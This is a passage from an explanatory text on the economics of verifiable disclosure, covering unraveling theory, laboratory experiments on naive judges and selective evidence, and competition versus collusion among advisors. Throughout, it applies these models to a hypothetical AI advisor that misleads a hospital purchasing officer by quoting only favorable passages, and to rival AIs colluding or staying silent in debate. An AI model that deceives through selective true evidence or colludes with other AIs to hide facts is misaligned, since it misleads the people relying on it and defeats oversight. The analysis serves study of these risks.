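| 10 | 50.2% | 0.002% |

With ten tests, silence would count heavily against an advisor, but it happens in only about 0.3% of cases because nearly every advisor has something favorable to show. A rule requiring the advisor to disclose one result would therefore change almost nothing. Farina and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure is largely ineffective when N is large compared with K.

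Skepticism doesn't help the judge, because she can't learn anything about this advisor from the nine missing results. An advisor with ten favorable results has to leave out nine, just as an advisor with only one favorable result does. If she assumed that all nine were unfavorable, she would reject even claims that all ten results support.

The judge learns more as K rises. Seeing three favorable results selected from ten raises her belief in the claim to 54.6%, compared with 88.9% if the three were unselected. Seeing eight favorable results selected from ten raises it to 98%, because a false claim rarely produces that many.

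Fishman and Hagerty showed in 1990 that when an advisor can show only one result, the judge may learn more or less as N grows. Suppose the test is so demanding that a true claim passes only 30% of the time and a false one 5%. A judge who accepts the claim whenever she sees a pass is right in 62.5% of cases if the advisor has run one test. If the advisor has run six, she is right in 81%, because a true claim now usually yields at least one pass and a false one still usually doesn't. With 50 tests, false claims nearly always yield a pass too, and she is right in only 54%. Farina and colleagues extend the result to other values of K and to tests with more than two outcomes. In their model, what the judge learns always falls to zero as N becomes large.

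A fluent AI advising someone in a hurry fits this model well. Farina and colleagues interpret a low K partly as the judge's inability to take in more evidence. An officer with an hour to spare, for example, may check only five quotations. The AI has read thousands of pages, so it can choose those five from hundreds of accurate passages. A better AI would find more passages, but the officer would have no more time to read them. An AI that writes well also makes the problem harder to notice, because it can build five unrepresentative passages into an account that seems typical of the file.

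She can do better by not letting the AI choose which results to report. If she picks one of the ten tests at random and asks for its result, a favorable answer raises her belief to 66.7% again. One randomly chosen result is more informative to her than three chosen by the AI. If she has time for all ten, she can list them and require an answer beside each name, so that she can see any omission.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies gaps of this kind in a model with two advocates and an audience that averages whatever it sees without correcting for selection. An institution sets how much prominence each piece of evidence will get. If an advocate withholds a piece, its prominence may be lost, or the advocate may be able to transfer that prominence to more favorable evidence. When the prominence is lost, a rare favorable finding carries only its own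 small weight. When advocates can transfer all of it, they present only their most extreme findings, and when there is a lot of evidence, the audience's conclusion no longer depends on the truth.

So far the judge has known how many tests there were. Often she doesn't, and then her suspicion hurts even an advisor with nothing to hide. Suppose she thinks the advisor is equally likely to have run one test or ten. One favorable result then raises her belief to 56%, even if the advisor ran only one test and reported it. If she knew there had been only one, her belief would rise to 66.7%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds a related effect when advisors may investigate further after a first investigation. The judge's suspicion that the advisor left some investigations unreported lowers its credibility, provided she is unsure how many it was able to run.

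In some cases there is no largest possible N. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes new hedge funds, which trade with internal money before they accept outside investors. Investors don't know when this period began. The manager can leave out the early weeks but cannot cut bad weeks from the middle of the record, so however long a record the manager shows, there might be earlier losses. In equilibrium, managers with poor records sometimes leave in early losses that they could have removed, and investors treat these records no worse than the shorter versions. Managers do this because, if everyone with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers whose records were only slightly poor would prefer to show them in full.

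### An advisor whose aims are unknown

In the example with whole numbers from 1 to 5, suppose that half of all advisors want a high guess, half want a low one, and the judge cannot tell them apart. If she guesses 3 after silence, an advisor that wants a high guess proves the number when it is 4 or 5 and stays silent when it is 1 or 2. An advisor that wants a low guess does the opposite. When the number is 3, she guesses 3 either way, so we assume the advisor discloses it.

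The hidden numbers are then 1, 2, 4 and 5 in equal proportions. Their average is 3, so the judge is right to guess 3 given what she knows, and no advisor gains by changing its plan. Each kind of advisor hides two of its five numbers, so 40% of cases stay hidden. In those cases her guess is always off by 1 or 2.

A small minority of advisors with the opposite aim is enough to prevent full disclosure. If 90% of advisors want a high guess and 10% a low one, the judge guesses about 1.8 after silence. Advisors in the majority then hide only a 1, while those in the minority hide everything from 2 to 5, so the judge meets silence in 26% of cases. Most silent advisors have a 1, but the few hiding a 4 or a 5 raise her guess enough that majority advisors with a 1 still gain from silence.

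Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, finds the same pattern in a model of a seller whose profit on a sale is hidden from the buyer. For example, a broker's clients may know that the broker earns commissions but not how large they are on each product. When the seller would gain from some sales and lose from others, it discloses good news about the products it wants to sell and bad news about those it doesn't, and hides the rest. If every sale brings some profit, the buyer can still read silence as bad news, so unraveling happens even if she doesn't know how much the seller earns.

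*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) combines uncertainty about the expert's aims with uncertainty about the amount of evidence. An expert advises on a choice between two options and can reveal any of the true arguments for either. The decision maker doesn't know how many arguments exist, or whether the expert is honest and reveals them all or is pushing one of the options.

Suppose first that a biased expert could only favor Right. It reveals every argument for Right, but usually some for Left as well, because an honest expert would rarely have arguments for only one side. Dziuda gives the example of an advertisement for the database program dBase IV, which admitted that it cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. Unless the report is very balanced, the decision maker judges by the number of arguments for Right and ignores those for Left, since she can't infer from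 them how many others the expert withheld.

If the expert might favor either option, a long report reveals the direction of any bias, because only an honest expert or one that favors Right would disclose many arguments for Right. The decision maker ignores a short report entirely, because it could come from an expert on either side who is hiding arguments of either kind.

Dziuda also finds that the decision maker may do better with an expert who knows less. A well-informed expert has more arguments, but the decision maker can predict more accurately how many a poorly informed one has, and so can better estimate how many are missing. She should choose the expert who knows more if the expert is probably honest, but one who knows less can be more useful if the expert is probably biased. On this reasoning, a hospital that distrusts its supplier might learn more from an AI that had read only a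 ten-page summary than from one that had read the whole file.

Even an advisor on the judge's side can withhold evidence. *The Limits of Verifiability* considers advisors who know more than their evidence can prove. For example, a doctor may have a reassuring test result but good reason to think it is a fluke. If the doctor's interests are close enough to the patient's, full disclosure of the evidence is neither an equilibrium nor efficient, because the evidence is sometimes misleading and a well-meaning advisor needs to be free to leave it out. The patient therefore cannot treat every omission as a sign of bad news.

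The usual remedy for hidden motives is to disclose them, and regulators often require financial advisors to declare their commissions. Disclosing them works in the game described so far, where Onuchic proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium once the buyer can see what each sale is worth to the seller.

But the result can reverse if the seller commits to a disclosure rule before learning the product's quality or profit, and the buyer knows the rule but not the profit. Such a seller uses disclosure to steer customers toward its more profitable products. In the simplest case, it publishes good news about those products and bad news about the less profitable ones. The seller has to reveal something to steer customers, but this reason for disclosing disappears once the profit is public.

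Whether the seller then withholds information depends on how buyers respond to it. Suppose a product's value is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.81, and a buyer's probability of buying is the square root of her estimate of that value. If the seller reveals the value, she buys with probability 0.5 or 0.9, which averages 70%. If it reveals nothing, she estimates the value at 0.53 and buys with probability 73%, so a seller with nothing to gain from steering prefers to reveal nothing. Onuchic shows that whenever demand flattens out in this way as the estimate rises and every sale is profitable, a seller with public motives reveals less than one with hidden motives. If demand instead becomes steeper as the estimate rises, the seller with public motives reveals more.

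Transparency can also reduce what the advisor knows. In Onuchic's model, the advisor is a seller who chooses how precisely to investigate the product, at a cost, and the buyer can see how thorough the investigation was. If the probability of a sale rises in a straight line with the buyer's estimate, information doesn't change the average number of sales, so the seller can use it only to steer the buyer. When the buyer always sees the seller's profit, the seller doesn't investigate at all. This holds even without commitment, so a rule that would make the seller disclose everything it knows can also stop it from learning anything.

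If a supplier sells two ventilators, its AI is closer to Onuchic's seller without commitment, because the officer doesn't know what rule the AI uses to pick quotations. If she learns which model the supplier would rather sell, she can interpret the AI's omissions correctly, and the AI gains less from them. But this applies only to what the AI has already read. A supplier that decides how much of the file the AI will read, and pays for the reading, may respond by having the AI read less.

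## One advisor in the laboratory

Unraveling works only if the judge draws the right conclusion from silence. Experimenters can test whether people do this, because they can remove the other obstacles. In the simplest experiments, the advisor always knows the number, can prove it for free and always wants a high guess, and the experimenters tell the judge all of this in the instructions.

### The numbers game with real players

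In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play the game with whole numbers from 1 to 5. Each person played 45 rounds, and in each round a computer formed new pairs at random and drew a number for each pair. The advisor saw the number and either reported it or said nothing, and could not send a false or vague report. The judge then guessed the number, in half steps from 1 to 5. Judges earned more for a closer guess, and advisors earned more for a higher one. In equilibrium, advisors report every number from 2 up, and judges guess 1 after silence.

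Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, people kept the same role throughout and never learned how a round had turned out. In the second, the computer reassigned roles at random before every round, again without feedback. The third version also reassigned roles, but after each round both players saw the true number, whether the advisor had reported it, the judge's guess and their own payoff.

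| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s disclosed | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Share of 2s disclosed | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Share of 3s disclosed | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Share of 4s disclosed | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Share of 5s disclosed | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
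| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Advisors nearly always disclosed a 4 or a 5, but without feedback they hid a 2 more often than they showed it. Judges treated silence as bad news. They would have guessed 3 if they had read nothing into it. With fixed roles, their guesses fell about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average of the hidden numbers. Because of the remaining error, judges earned 21% to 26% less after silence than they would have earned in the fully revealing equilibrium.

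The result also held on a longer scale. When another 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6, while judges guessed 3.4 on average.

### Why hiding paid

An advisor who proves they have a 2 should get a guess of 2. In the fixed-role version, advisors who stayed silent got an average guess of 2.24. Advisors with a 2 were therefore better off staying silent, and advisors with a 3 were better off proving it, which is roughly how they behaved.

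The advisors seem to have understood how judges responded to silence. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them what judges had guessed, on average, when the advisor disclosed nothing. Advisors in the fixed-role version answered 2.27, which was almost exactly right. About 87% of their choices fitted their own answer: they disclosed numbers above the guess they expected and hid numbers below it. Their judges were more generous than the theory assumes, and the advisors acted accordingly.

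The judges' beliefs were less accurate. Judges in the fixed-role version estimated that advisors had disclosed a 2 in 27% of cases, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated how often advisors disclosed a 3. A judge who thinks many advisors withhold a 3 will underestimate how bad a sign silence is, and the judges' guesses closely followed their stated beliefs.

To measure naivety, Jin and colleagues described each judge's belief after silence as a mixture of the correct belief, based on the numbers that advisors actually hid, and the fully naive belief that all five numbers are still equally likely. In the fixed-role version, the mixture that best explained the guesses gave the naive belief a weight between 4% and 59%. The range is so wide because judges could guess only in half steps, so many beliefs lead to the same guess.

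These weights describe an average belief, not the share of judges who are naive. When Jin and colleagues fitted the mixture to each judge separately, most judges came out near one end or the other. The somewhat naive average therefore combines people who saw through silence with people who inferred almost nothing from it. An advisor who can't tell which kind of judge it faces will still find it worthwhile to hide a 2 if enough judges are naive.

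Some judges misreported even numbers shown on their screens, and a few may have guessed high to be kind to the advisor. Jin and colleagues estimated both tendencies from rounds in which the advisor had disclosed, and found that they fell far short of explaining the judges' guesses when the advisor stayed silent.

### What feedback changes

In the version with feedback, judges learned to guess lower after silence. Their average guess fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Over all 45 rounds, the estimated weight on the naive belief was at most 14%. Judges who had just learned that their guess was too high tended to guess lower the next time, and advisors responded by disclosing more of their 2s.

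When roles were fixed and judges got no feedback, their guesses also fell slightly, from 2.33 to 2.18. But the hidden numbers fell more, from 1.81 to 1.59, so the judges' error was no smaller at the end than at the start. Changing roles without feedback helped only a little. People who had hidden low numbers as advisors a few rounds earlier still guessed too high as judges when an advisor stayed silent.

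Feedback helped only when it concerned the judge's own mistakes. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed everyone in the two versions with changing roles how many times advisors had reported and withheld each number, from which a judge could have worked out the average hidden number. Over the next five rounds, judges' guesses did not fall significantly, and if anything rose. Higher stakes didn't help judges either. When people from the fixed-role version made one more decision for ten times the money, advisors made smaller errors but judges did about as badly as before.

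Experience in one game may also not help people in another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people struggled to apply what they had learned to a game with a different number of possible values.

This is discouraging for a hospital's purchasing officer. She may buy ventilators only once in several years, and if the AI leaves out the third safety report, she may never learn what was in it. Jin and colleagues expect unraveling for qualities that buyers discover immediately and repeatedly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, but much less of it for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen.

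Earlier market experiments, which also relied on repetition, had more favorable results. In 1989 Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey studied "blind bidding", the practice of selling films to cinemas that have not seen them. In their experiment, sellers knew an item's quality and could reveal it for free before buyers bid in an auction. The price and quality of unrevealed items both fell, as the theory predicts. Sellers learned to reveal quality over 16 to 22 rounds, though never completely.

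Ronald King and David Wallin ran similar markets in 1991. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) read both sets of experiments as consistent with the feedback version of the numbers game, because buyers were naive at first and improved with experience. In a separate experiment, King and Wallin left buyers unsure whether the seller was informed. Theory predicts some hiding in that case, and the results broadly matched the prediction.

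It is hard to say how much of the movement towards full revelation came from competition among the buyers and how much from practice. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions, especially those in which the winner pays its own bid, introduce their own biases, which is one reason they chose a game with a single judge.

### Talking it over, a familiar setting and a second number

If judges rarely get feedback, something else might make them more skeptical. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested two possibilities with 303 people at the University of Nottingham. Participants played the numbers game for 30 rounds with fixed roles and no feedback, but each advisor faced two judges. In the baseline, the judges guessed separately. In the consultation version, the two judges could exchange typed messages for up to a minute before guessing. In the third version, the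 advisor became a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating, on a card modeled on those used by British restaurants.

Neither change made a significant difference. Advisors' hidden numbers averaged 1.96 in the baseline, 1.96 with consultation and 1.82 with the hygiene ratings. The judges' guesses were 2.26, 2.23 and 2.19. In all three versions the judges underestimated how often advisors disclosed high numbers.

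The messages may explain why talking had so little effect. Judges used the chat in fewer than half of the rounds, and only 3% of messages contained anything like the unraveling argument, such as the remark that an advisor would surely have revealed a 3, 4 or 5. Pairs who wrote such messages guessed lower. Most of the other pairs discussed which number to enter or chatted about something else. Even a judge who hears the right argument can't confirm it in this setting, because she never learns the hidden number.

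Nottingham's advisors were also less astute than those at Harvard, where Jin and colleagues ran their sessions. In the baseline they disclosed a 3 only 63% of the time, although judges guessed 2.26 on average when an advisor stayed silent. Many of them would have earned more by disclosing. Montero and Sheth therefore attribute incomplete unraveling partly to the advisors, who disclosed too little even given how naive the judges were.

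Real sellers behave similarly. Montero and Sheth compare their results with a study of salad dressings by Mathios, who found that makers disclosed fat content almost always when it was low, about 60% of the time when it was medium and about 9% of the time when it was high. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that film studios tended to withhold weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences did not fully infer that the withheld films were weaker.

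Farina and Leccese tried a different aid. They reasoned that people might notice an omission more easily when the advisor had disclosed something else. An investor who hears about a firm's sales in New York but not in Boston has reason to wonder about Boston. In their experiment, 60 people played the usual game with one number, and another 60 played a version in which the advisor held two independent numbers and could disclose both, either or neither. The judge guessed each number. Players kept the same role for 50 rounds and received no feedback.

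Advisors with two numbers disclosed more of the bad ones. The share of 1s and 2s they disclosed rose from 16.5% to 33.4%, while disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. They believed judges would be more suspicious if only one number was hidden. They expected judges to guess 1.75 for a number hidden beside a disclosed one, but 1.97 if both were hidden.

Judges guessed 2.25 for a hidden number in the one-number game and 2.58 in the two-number game, although the hidden numbers in both games averaged less than 2. Judges who had seen one number were no more skeptical about the other than judges who had seen neither. They thought it quite possible that the hidden number was higher than the disclosed one, although advisors who disclosed only one number nearly always disclosed the higher one.

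So the judges received more information than in the one-number game because the advisors overestimated how suspicious they were. This benefit is fragile, because an advisor that observed many judges, as a widely used AI system could, would discover that the suspicion was missing and could go back to hiding its 2s.

### Choosing the best of many

In all these games the advisor has one or two facts, so it can mislead only by leaving something out. Farina and colleagues tested an advisor that holds N pieces of evidence and can show at most K. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried an A, 25% a B, 20% a C and 10% a D. In the yellow urn, these proportions were reversed. The advisor saw the color of the urn and the letters on N balls drawn from it, and could show the judge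 up to K of those balls. The judge then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the advisor earned more the higher this figure was.

K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, which makes six versions. Everyone kept one role for 30 rounds and received full feedback after each round. The results below come from the last 15 rounds. The last three columns give the correlation between the urn's color and a judge's answer, which is 0 if the judge learns nothing and 1 if she always knows the color. The "ideal judge" is a hypothetical judge who knows exactly how the advisors in each version behaved and applies Bayes' rule.

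| Balls the advisor may show (K) | Balls the advisor sees (N) | Share of permitted balls shown | Theory | Ideal judge | Actual judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When advisors had no choice of balls, they left about a third of the permitted places empty. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always had something favorable to show, so they filled nearly every place, selecting what to show instead of withholding it. If A counts as 4 points and D as 1, balls shown at random would average 2.5 points, but advisors who could show one ball out of ten averaged 3.63.

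Raising the disclosure limit K from 1 to 3 helped judges only when there were few balls. With ten balls, it increased what judges learned from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50, it made no significant difference, and the measured figure fell. An officer who can check three of the AI's quotations instead of one gains a great deal if the file contains ten relevant passages, and perhaps nothing if it contains 50.

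### Advisors who would rather not deceive

In theory, one ball chosen from 50 should be almost uninformative, with a correlation of 0.06. An ideal judge facing these advisors would have reached 0.38, because the advisors revealed much more than their interests required.

Farina and colleagues traced this to a minority of advisors they call "deception averse". These advisors showed their best balls when the urn was red, like everyone else, but when it was yellow they held back the As that would have suggested a red urn, and often showed their worst balls instead. They made up 9% of advisors in the version with three balls out of ten, and 17% in the version with three out of fifty. In the fifty-ball version, they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for advisors who played close to the equilibrium.

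None of them could have lied, since every ball was real. They were reluctant to mislead with a true message, which is deception in Sobel's sense. Earlier disclosure experiments couldn't have detected this reluctance, because theory already predicts that advisors in those games reveal everything, so it couldn't make them reveal more. This minority gives some protection to a judge advised by people, but she cannot assume the same protection from an AI whose supplier trained it to win sales.

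### Judges who adjust, but not enough

Farina and colleagues also found that judges partly understood selection. When the advisor had only one ball and showed an A, judges put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average. Bayes' rule gives the same figure if the ball is taken at face value, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10). When the advisor had chosen the A from 50 balls, judges said 64%.

That adjustment is large, but it should have been larger. If every advisor with an A had shown one, the right answer would have been almost exactly 50%, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. The deception-averse advisors made an A somewhat better evidence than that, but even allowing for how advisors actually behaved, judges in this version were about 10 percentage points too optimistic.

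Judges made errors of similar size when the advisor disclosed nothing. In the versions without selection, judges who saw no balls were 10 points too optimistic when K was 1 and 15 points too optimistic when K was 3. They were most accurate when they saw unselected evidence. Selection did more harm overall because judges faced it in nearly every round when N was large, whereas they faced concealed evidence only about a third of the time when N equaled K.

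In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) also found that judges didn't allow enough for an advisor's manipulation of the evidence. The judges still sometimes benefited from the manipulation. This is possible in theory because an advisor can use its own knowledge to choose what to show.

As in the model, a rule forcing advisors to show K balls would have changed little where N was large. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the version with a single ball, where it is most likely to work. In the simulation, what judges learned stayed at 0.32 if they read the balls as before and rose to 0.34 if they read them correctly on average. The rule stops some advisors from hiding a bad ball, but it also forces a deception-averse advisor with a yellow urn to show a misleading A that it would otherwise have withheld.

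### Cursed beliefs or too few steps?

Two accounts of these errors compete in the literature. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005 that people underestimate how much the actions of others depend on what those others know. They call such people "cursed", by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions. A fully cursed judge sees no connection between an advisor's silence and its number, so she keeps guessing 3. A partly cursed judge ends up between 3 and the true average of the hidden numbers. In the fixed-role version of the numbers game, a rough calculation puts the weight on 3 at

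(2.24 − 1.73) / (3 − 1.73) ≈ 0.4.

For the last 15 rounds with feedback, the same calculation gives about 0.02.

On the other account, people reason strategically but stop after a few steps. A level-0 person acts without any strategy, a level-1 person gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. If level-0 advisors disclose at random, whatever their number, a level-1 judge guesses 3 after silence. Judges who reason further follow more steps of the unraveling argument, so their guesses move towards 1.

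Both accounts thus start with a judge who guesses 3, and the naive belief that Jin and colleagues estimated is consistent with either. Removing the human judge helps to tell the accounts apart.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, studied disclosure with a game about a labor market. Six workers with different productivities each decided whether to reveal their own, at a cost. A computer played the employers. Workers who revealed earned their productivity minus the cost, and workers who concealed earned the average productivity of everyone who concealed. Theory predicted that five of the six workers, or 83.3%, would reveal in the main version, but only slightly more than half did. Since the computer was programmed to draw the correct inference from silence every time, naive judges can't be the whole explanation for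 incomplete unraveling.

The same team tested the second account directly in Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*. The six workers' productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and everyone knew the list. Suppose revealing costs 100. If everyone conceals, each worker gets the average of all six, 483. The best worker gets 507 by revealing, and so gains even if nobody else reveals. The second-best gets 482 by revealing, and so should reveal only if they expect the best worker to, which would lower the average of the remaining five to 458. The third has to predict what the second will do, and the fifth has to follow the argument through five steps. The shares that revealed among the top five workers, from most to least productive, were 73%, 91%, 64%, 45% and 0%.

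Benndorf and colleagues then made the reasoning easier. They cut the cost to 28, so that each of the top three workers gained by revealing even if all the others concealed. In some groups, they also let workers watch each other's current choices on a screen for five minutes and revise their own at any time. The screen also showed the payoff from each choice, so these workers didn't have to predict anything.

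| Revelation by the five workers who should reveal | Choices hidden from each other | Choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 | 55% | 67% |
| Cost of 28 | 78% | 95% |

With both aids, unraveling was nearly complete. At the higher cost, the gain from making choices visible was not statistically significant. At that cost, a single worker who refuses to reveal can halt the process, because if the best worker conceals, the second-best has no reason to reveal. Benndorf and colleagues also predicted the results from how many steps people had taken in an earlier experiment, where 82% managed at least one step, 45% at least three and 7% five. The predictions fitted the results well.

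This is good evidence that limited reasoning holds back advisors when each must anticipate several others. It does not rule out that some workers were cursed about one another, assuming that those who concealed had average productivity. It is also weaker evidence about a lone advisor, who needs to predict only one judge. The advisors in the experiment by Jin and colleagues predicted their judges well.

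The evidence on judges leans the other way. If their only problem were a wrong idea of what advisors do, a table of what advisors had done should have corrected it. Jin and colleagues showed judges such a table and saw no improvement, though they observed only five further rounds. Even with the table, the judges seem to have had trouble inferring what an advisor must know from the advisor's silence. The two-number game also suggests this. Judges treated a blank beside a 4 as if it had nothing to do with the 4, although a level-1 judge who thought that advisors disclose at random would do that too.

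Neither account fits if all judges make the same mistake to the same degree. A fully naive judge would have given the same answer whether the advisor chose its A from one ball or from fifty, but the average judge did not. Farina and colleagues can reproduce the judges' pattern of errors with a fixed mixture of two types, those who correct fully for both silence and selection and those who correct for neither.

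## What an opponent adds when both know the same facts

The judges in these experiments had trouble drawing conclusions from what an advisor left out. An opponent can help by showing the judge the missing fact, so she doesn't have to infer it.

In the earlier game with numbers from 1 to 5, a naive judge guesses 3 after silence. A single advisor that wants a high guess hides a 1 or a 2, so she is wrong in two cases out of five.

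Adding an opponent that also knows the number and can prove it, but wants the guess to be as low as possible, makes the judge right every time, even though she is as naive as before. If the number is 1 or 2, the opponent proves it. If it is 4 or 5, the first advisor does. If it is 3, the judge guesses 3 even when both stay silent. Vague messages don't help either side. If the number is 4 and the first advisor proves only that it is at least 4, the judge would guess 4.5, the average of 4 and 5, so the opponent proves that it is 4.

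### The general argument

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), the working paper for their 1986 article, examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes Milgrom and Roberts's main result for verifiable messages: if in every state some advisor wants the judge to know that state, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium.

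1. Suppose that in some state the advisors' plans lead the judge to a wrong decision, meaning one she would not make if she knew all the facts.
2. By assumption, at least one advisor would prefer the decision she would make if she knew them.
3. That advisor can prove the facts. The other advisor can't contradict them, because it can show only true things. So the advisor that proves them gets the decision it prefers.
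4. It therefore gains by changing its plan, which means that the original plans were not an equilibrium.

Both advisors proving everything is an equilibrium, because neither can change the outcome by withholding something the other has already shown.

The proof doesn't depend on how the judge interprets silence. She has to decide correctly once she has seen the facts, but she doesn't have to know which advisor wants what, or what the possibilities were. Suppose a rival manufacturer's AI has read the same file as the first AI and gains if the hospital's purchasing officer turns the ventilator down. The officer doesn't need to know that there was a third safety test, because the rival's AI will show her the report that the ventilator failed it.

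An opponent also removes an equilibrium that even a sophisticated judge could not rule out with one advisor. In the approve-or-reject version of the numbers game, that equilibrium lets an advisor whose number is 1 win approval by staying silent. An opponent that wants a rejection would prove that the number is 1.

This depends on the advisors' interests, and adding more advisors is not enough. If two advisors both want a high guess, both will hide a 1 from a naive judge. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally sufficient when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. When the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill.

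They find that it also helps if the judge is trying to serve the parties themselves. For example, if she wants the decision with the greatest total benefit to them, any other decision gives a lower total, so at least one party is worse off and has a reason to correct her. In other settings, the judge needs both competing advisors and her own skepticism.

### Where the argument can fail

The advisors may know different facts. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to publish a test that tells every patient how well that company's drug would work for them. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. The figures below are the shares of all patients who buy from company 1 and company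 2.

| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more if it publishes no tests, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. But each would publish a test of the other's drug. If both companies could test both drugs, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

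Even when both advisors know everything, there may be a fact that neither wants the judge to know. Suppose the file shows that patients do just as well with a cheap mask as with any ventilator. The officer should then buy neither machine. The manufacturers compete over which ventilator she buys, but both want her to buy one, so both would lose by telling her about the mask.

A mistake can also go uncorrected when the advisor's and opponent's payoffs are exactly opposed. In the earlier game with three possible truths, the advisor gained if the judge picked B when the truth was A, C when it was B, or A when it was C. Suppose an opponent loses whatever the advisor gains, and a naive judge picks C when neither of them speaks. If the truth is B, the opponent would lose from that choice, so it corrects her. If the truth is A, picking C is a mistake, but neither the advisor nor the opponent gains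 or loses from it, so neither has a reason to speak.

Sometimes nobody can prove the fact that would correct an advisor. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of playing the piano. Someone who can play can prove it by playing, but someone who can't has no way to prove that. If two advisors disagree about whether a candidate can play, and she can't, the advisor who is right can't prove it. An AI that works by quotation has the same problem if the ventilator's file is missing something important, such as a long-term trial, because it has no passage to quote that shows the trial is missing.

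The judge must also understand the fact. Suppose the failed report gives a leak rate but doesn't mention that it is above the legal limit. The rival's AI can quote the figure, and the manufacturer's AI can reply that such figures are normal. If the limit isn't in the file, the officer has a true number and two conflicting opinions about what it means.

### Collusion

Finally, the advisors might agree to keep quiet. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists collusion among the possible failures of debate between AI systems. When one advisor's gain is exactly the other's loss, they can't both benefit from hiding a fact. But in practice the gain and the loss are seldom equal. Suppose the manufacturer would lose $100,000 in profit if the officer saw the failed test, while its rival, with a smaller margin, would gain only $60,000. Then both are better off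 if the manufacturer pays the rival $80,000 to say nothing.

Much can stay hidden when disclosure requires mutual consent. Lipman describes a model by Paula Onuchic and João Ramos in which two members of a team each want the judge to think well of their own work. The judge sees the quality of both pieces of work or of neither, and if she sees neither, she can't tell who objected. If either member can disclose alone, unraveling leads to full disclosure. If both must agree, each objects when their own quality is below what the judge would assume after silence. If both qualities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in one equilibrium each member objects when their own is below 0.38. The judge then sees neither quality in 62% of cases, even though she reasons correctly.

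Advisors can also protect each other without agreeing to. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when advisors speak in turn, each may keep quiet about a fact it would like the judge to know, because revealing it would provoke the other into revealing more. Suppose both ventilators failed a test. If one AI reveals its rival's failure, the rival may reveal the first one's, and the officer may buy neither. Both AIs may therefore prefer to stay silent and keep an even chance of the sale.

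Collusion is not always bad for the judge. The two drug companies would together sell to 68% of patients if they published both tests and 50% if they published neither, so they would publish both if they colluded. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that when advisors choose their tests at the same time, competition never produces less information than collusion if each advisor can reveal on its own as much as all of them can together. The companies meet this condition if each can test both drugs, but not if each can test only its own.

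### When advisors can prove only part of the truth

In the proof above, an advisor could establish all the relevant facts at once. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that advisors with conflicting preferences need to be able to prove surprisingly little if they speak in turn.

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, illustrates this with a judge who must set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low figure and can prove that any single wrong figure is wrong, but cannot prove which figure is right. The judge has time for two messages.

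If both messages come from the defendant, who has the evidence, they rule out only two figures, and in any equilibrium the judge will sometimes be left with at least 998 possible figures. Suppose the plaintiff names a figure and the defendant replies. If the defendant proves the figure wrong, the judge awards the minimum. Otherwise, she accepts it. A plaintiff who names too high a figure gets the minimum, because the defendant will refute it, and one who names too low a figure gets less than the true figure would bring. The defendant can't refute the true figure, so the plaintiff names it, and the judge learns more from this unsupported claim and the chance to reply than she would from 500 pieces of the defendant's evidence.

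The order matters. If both spoke at once, the defendant would not know which figure to rule out.

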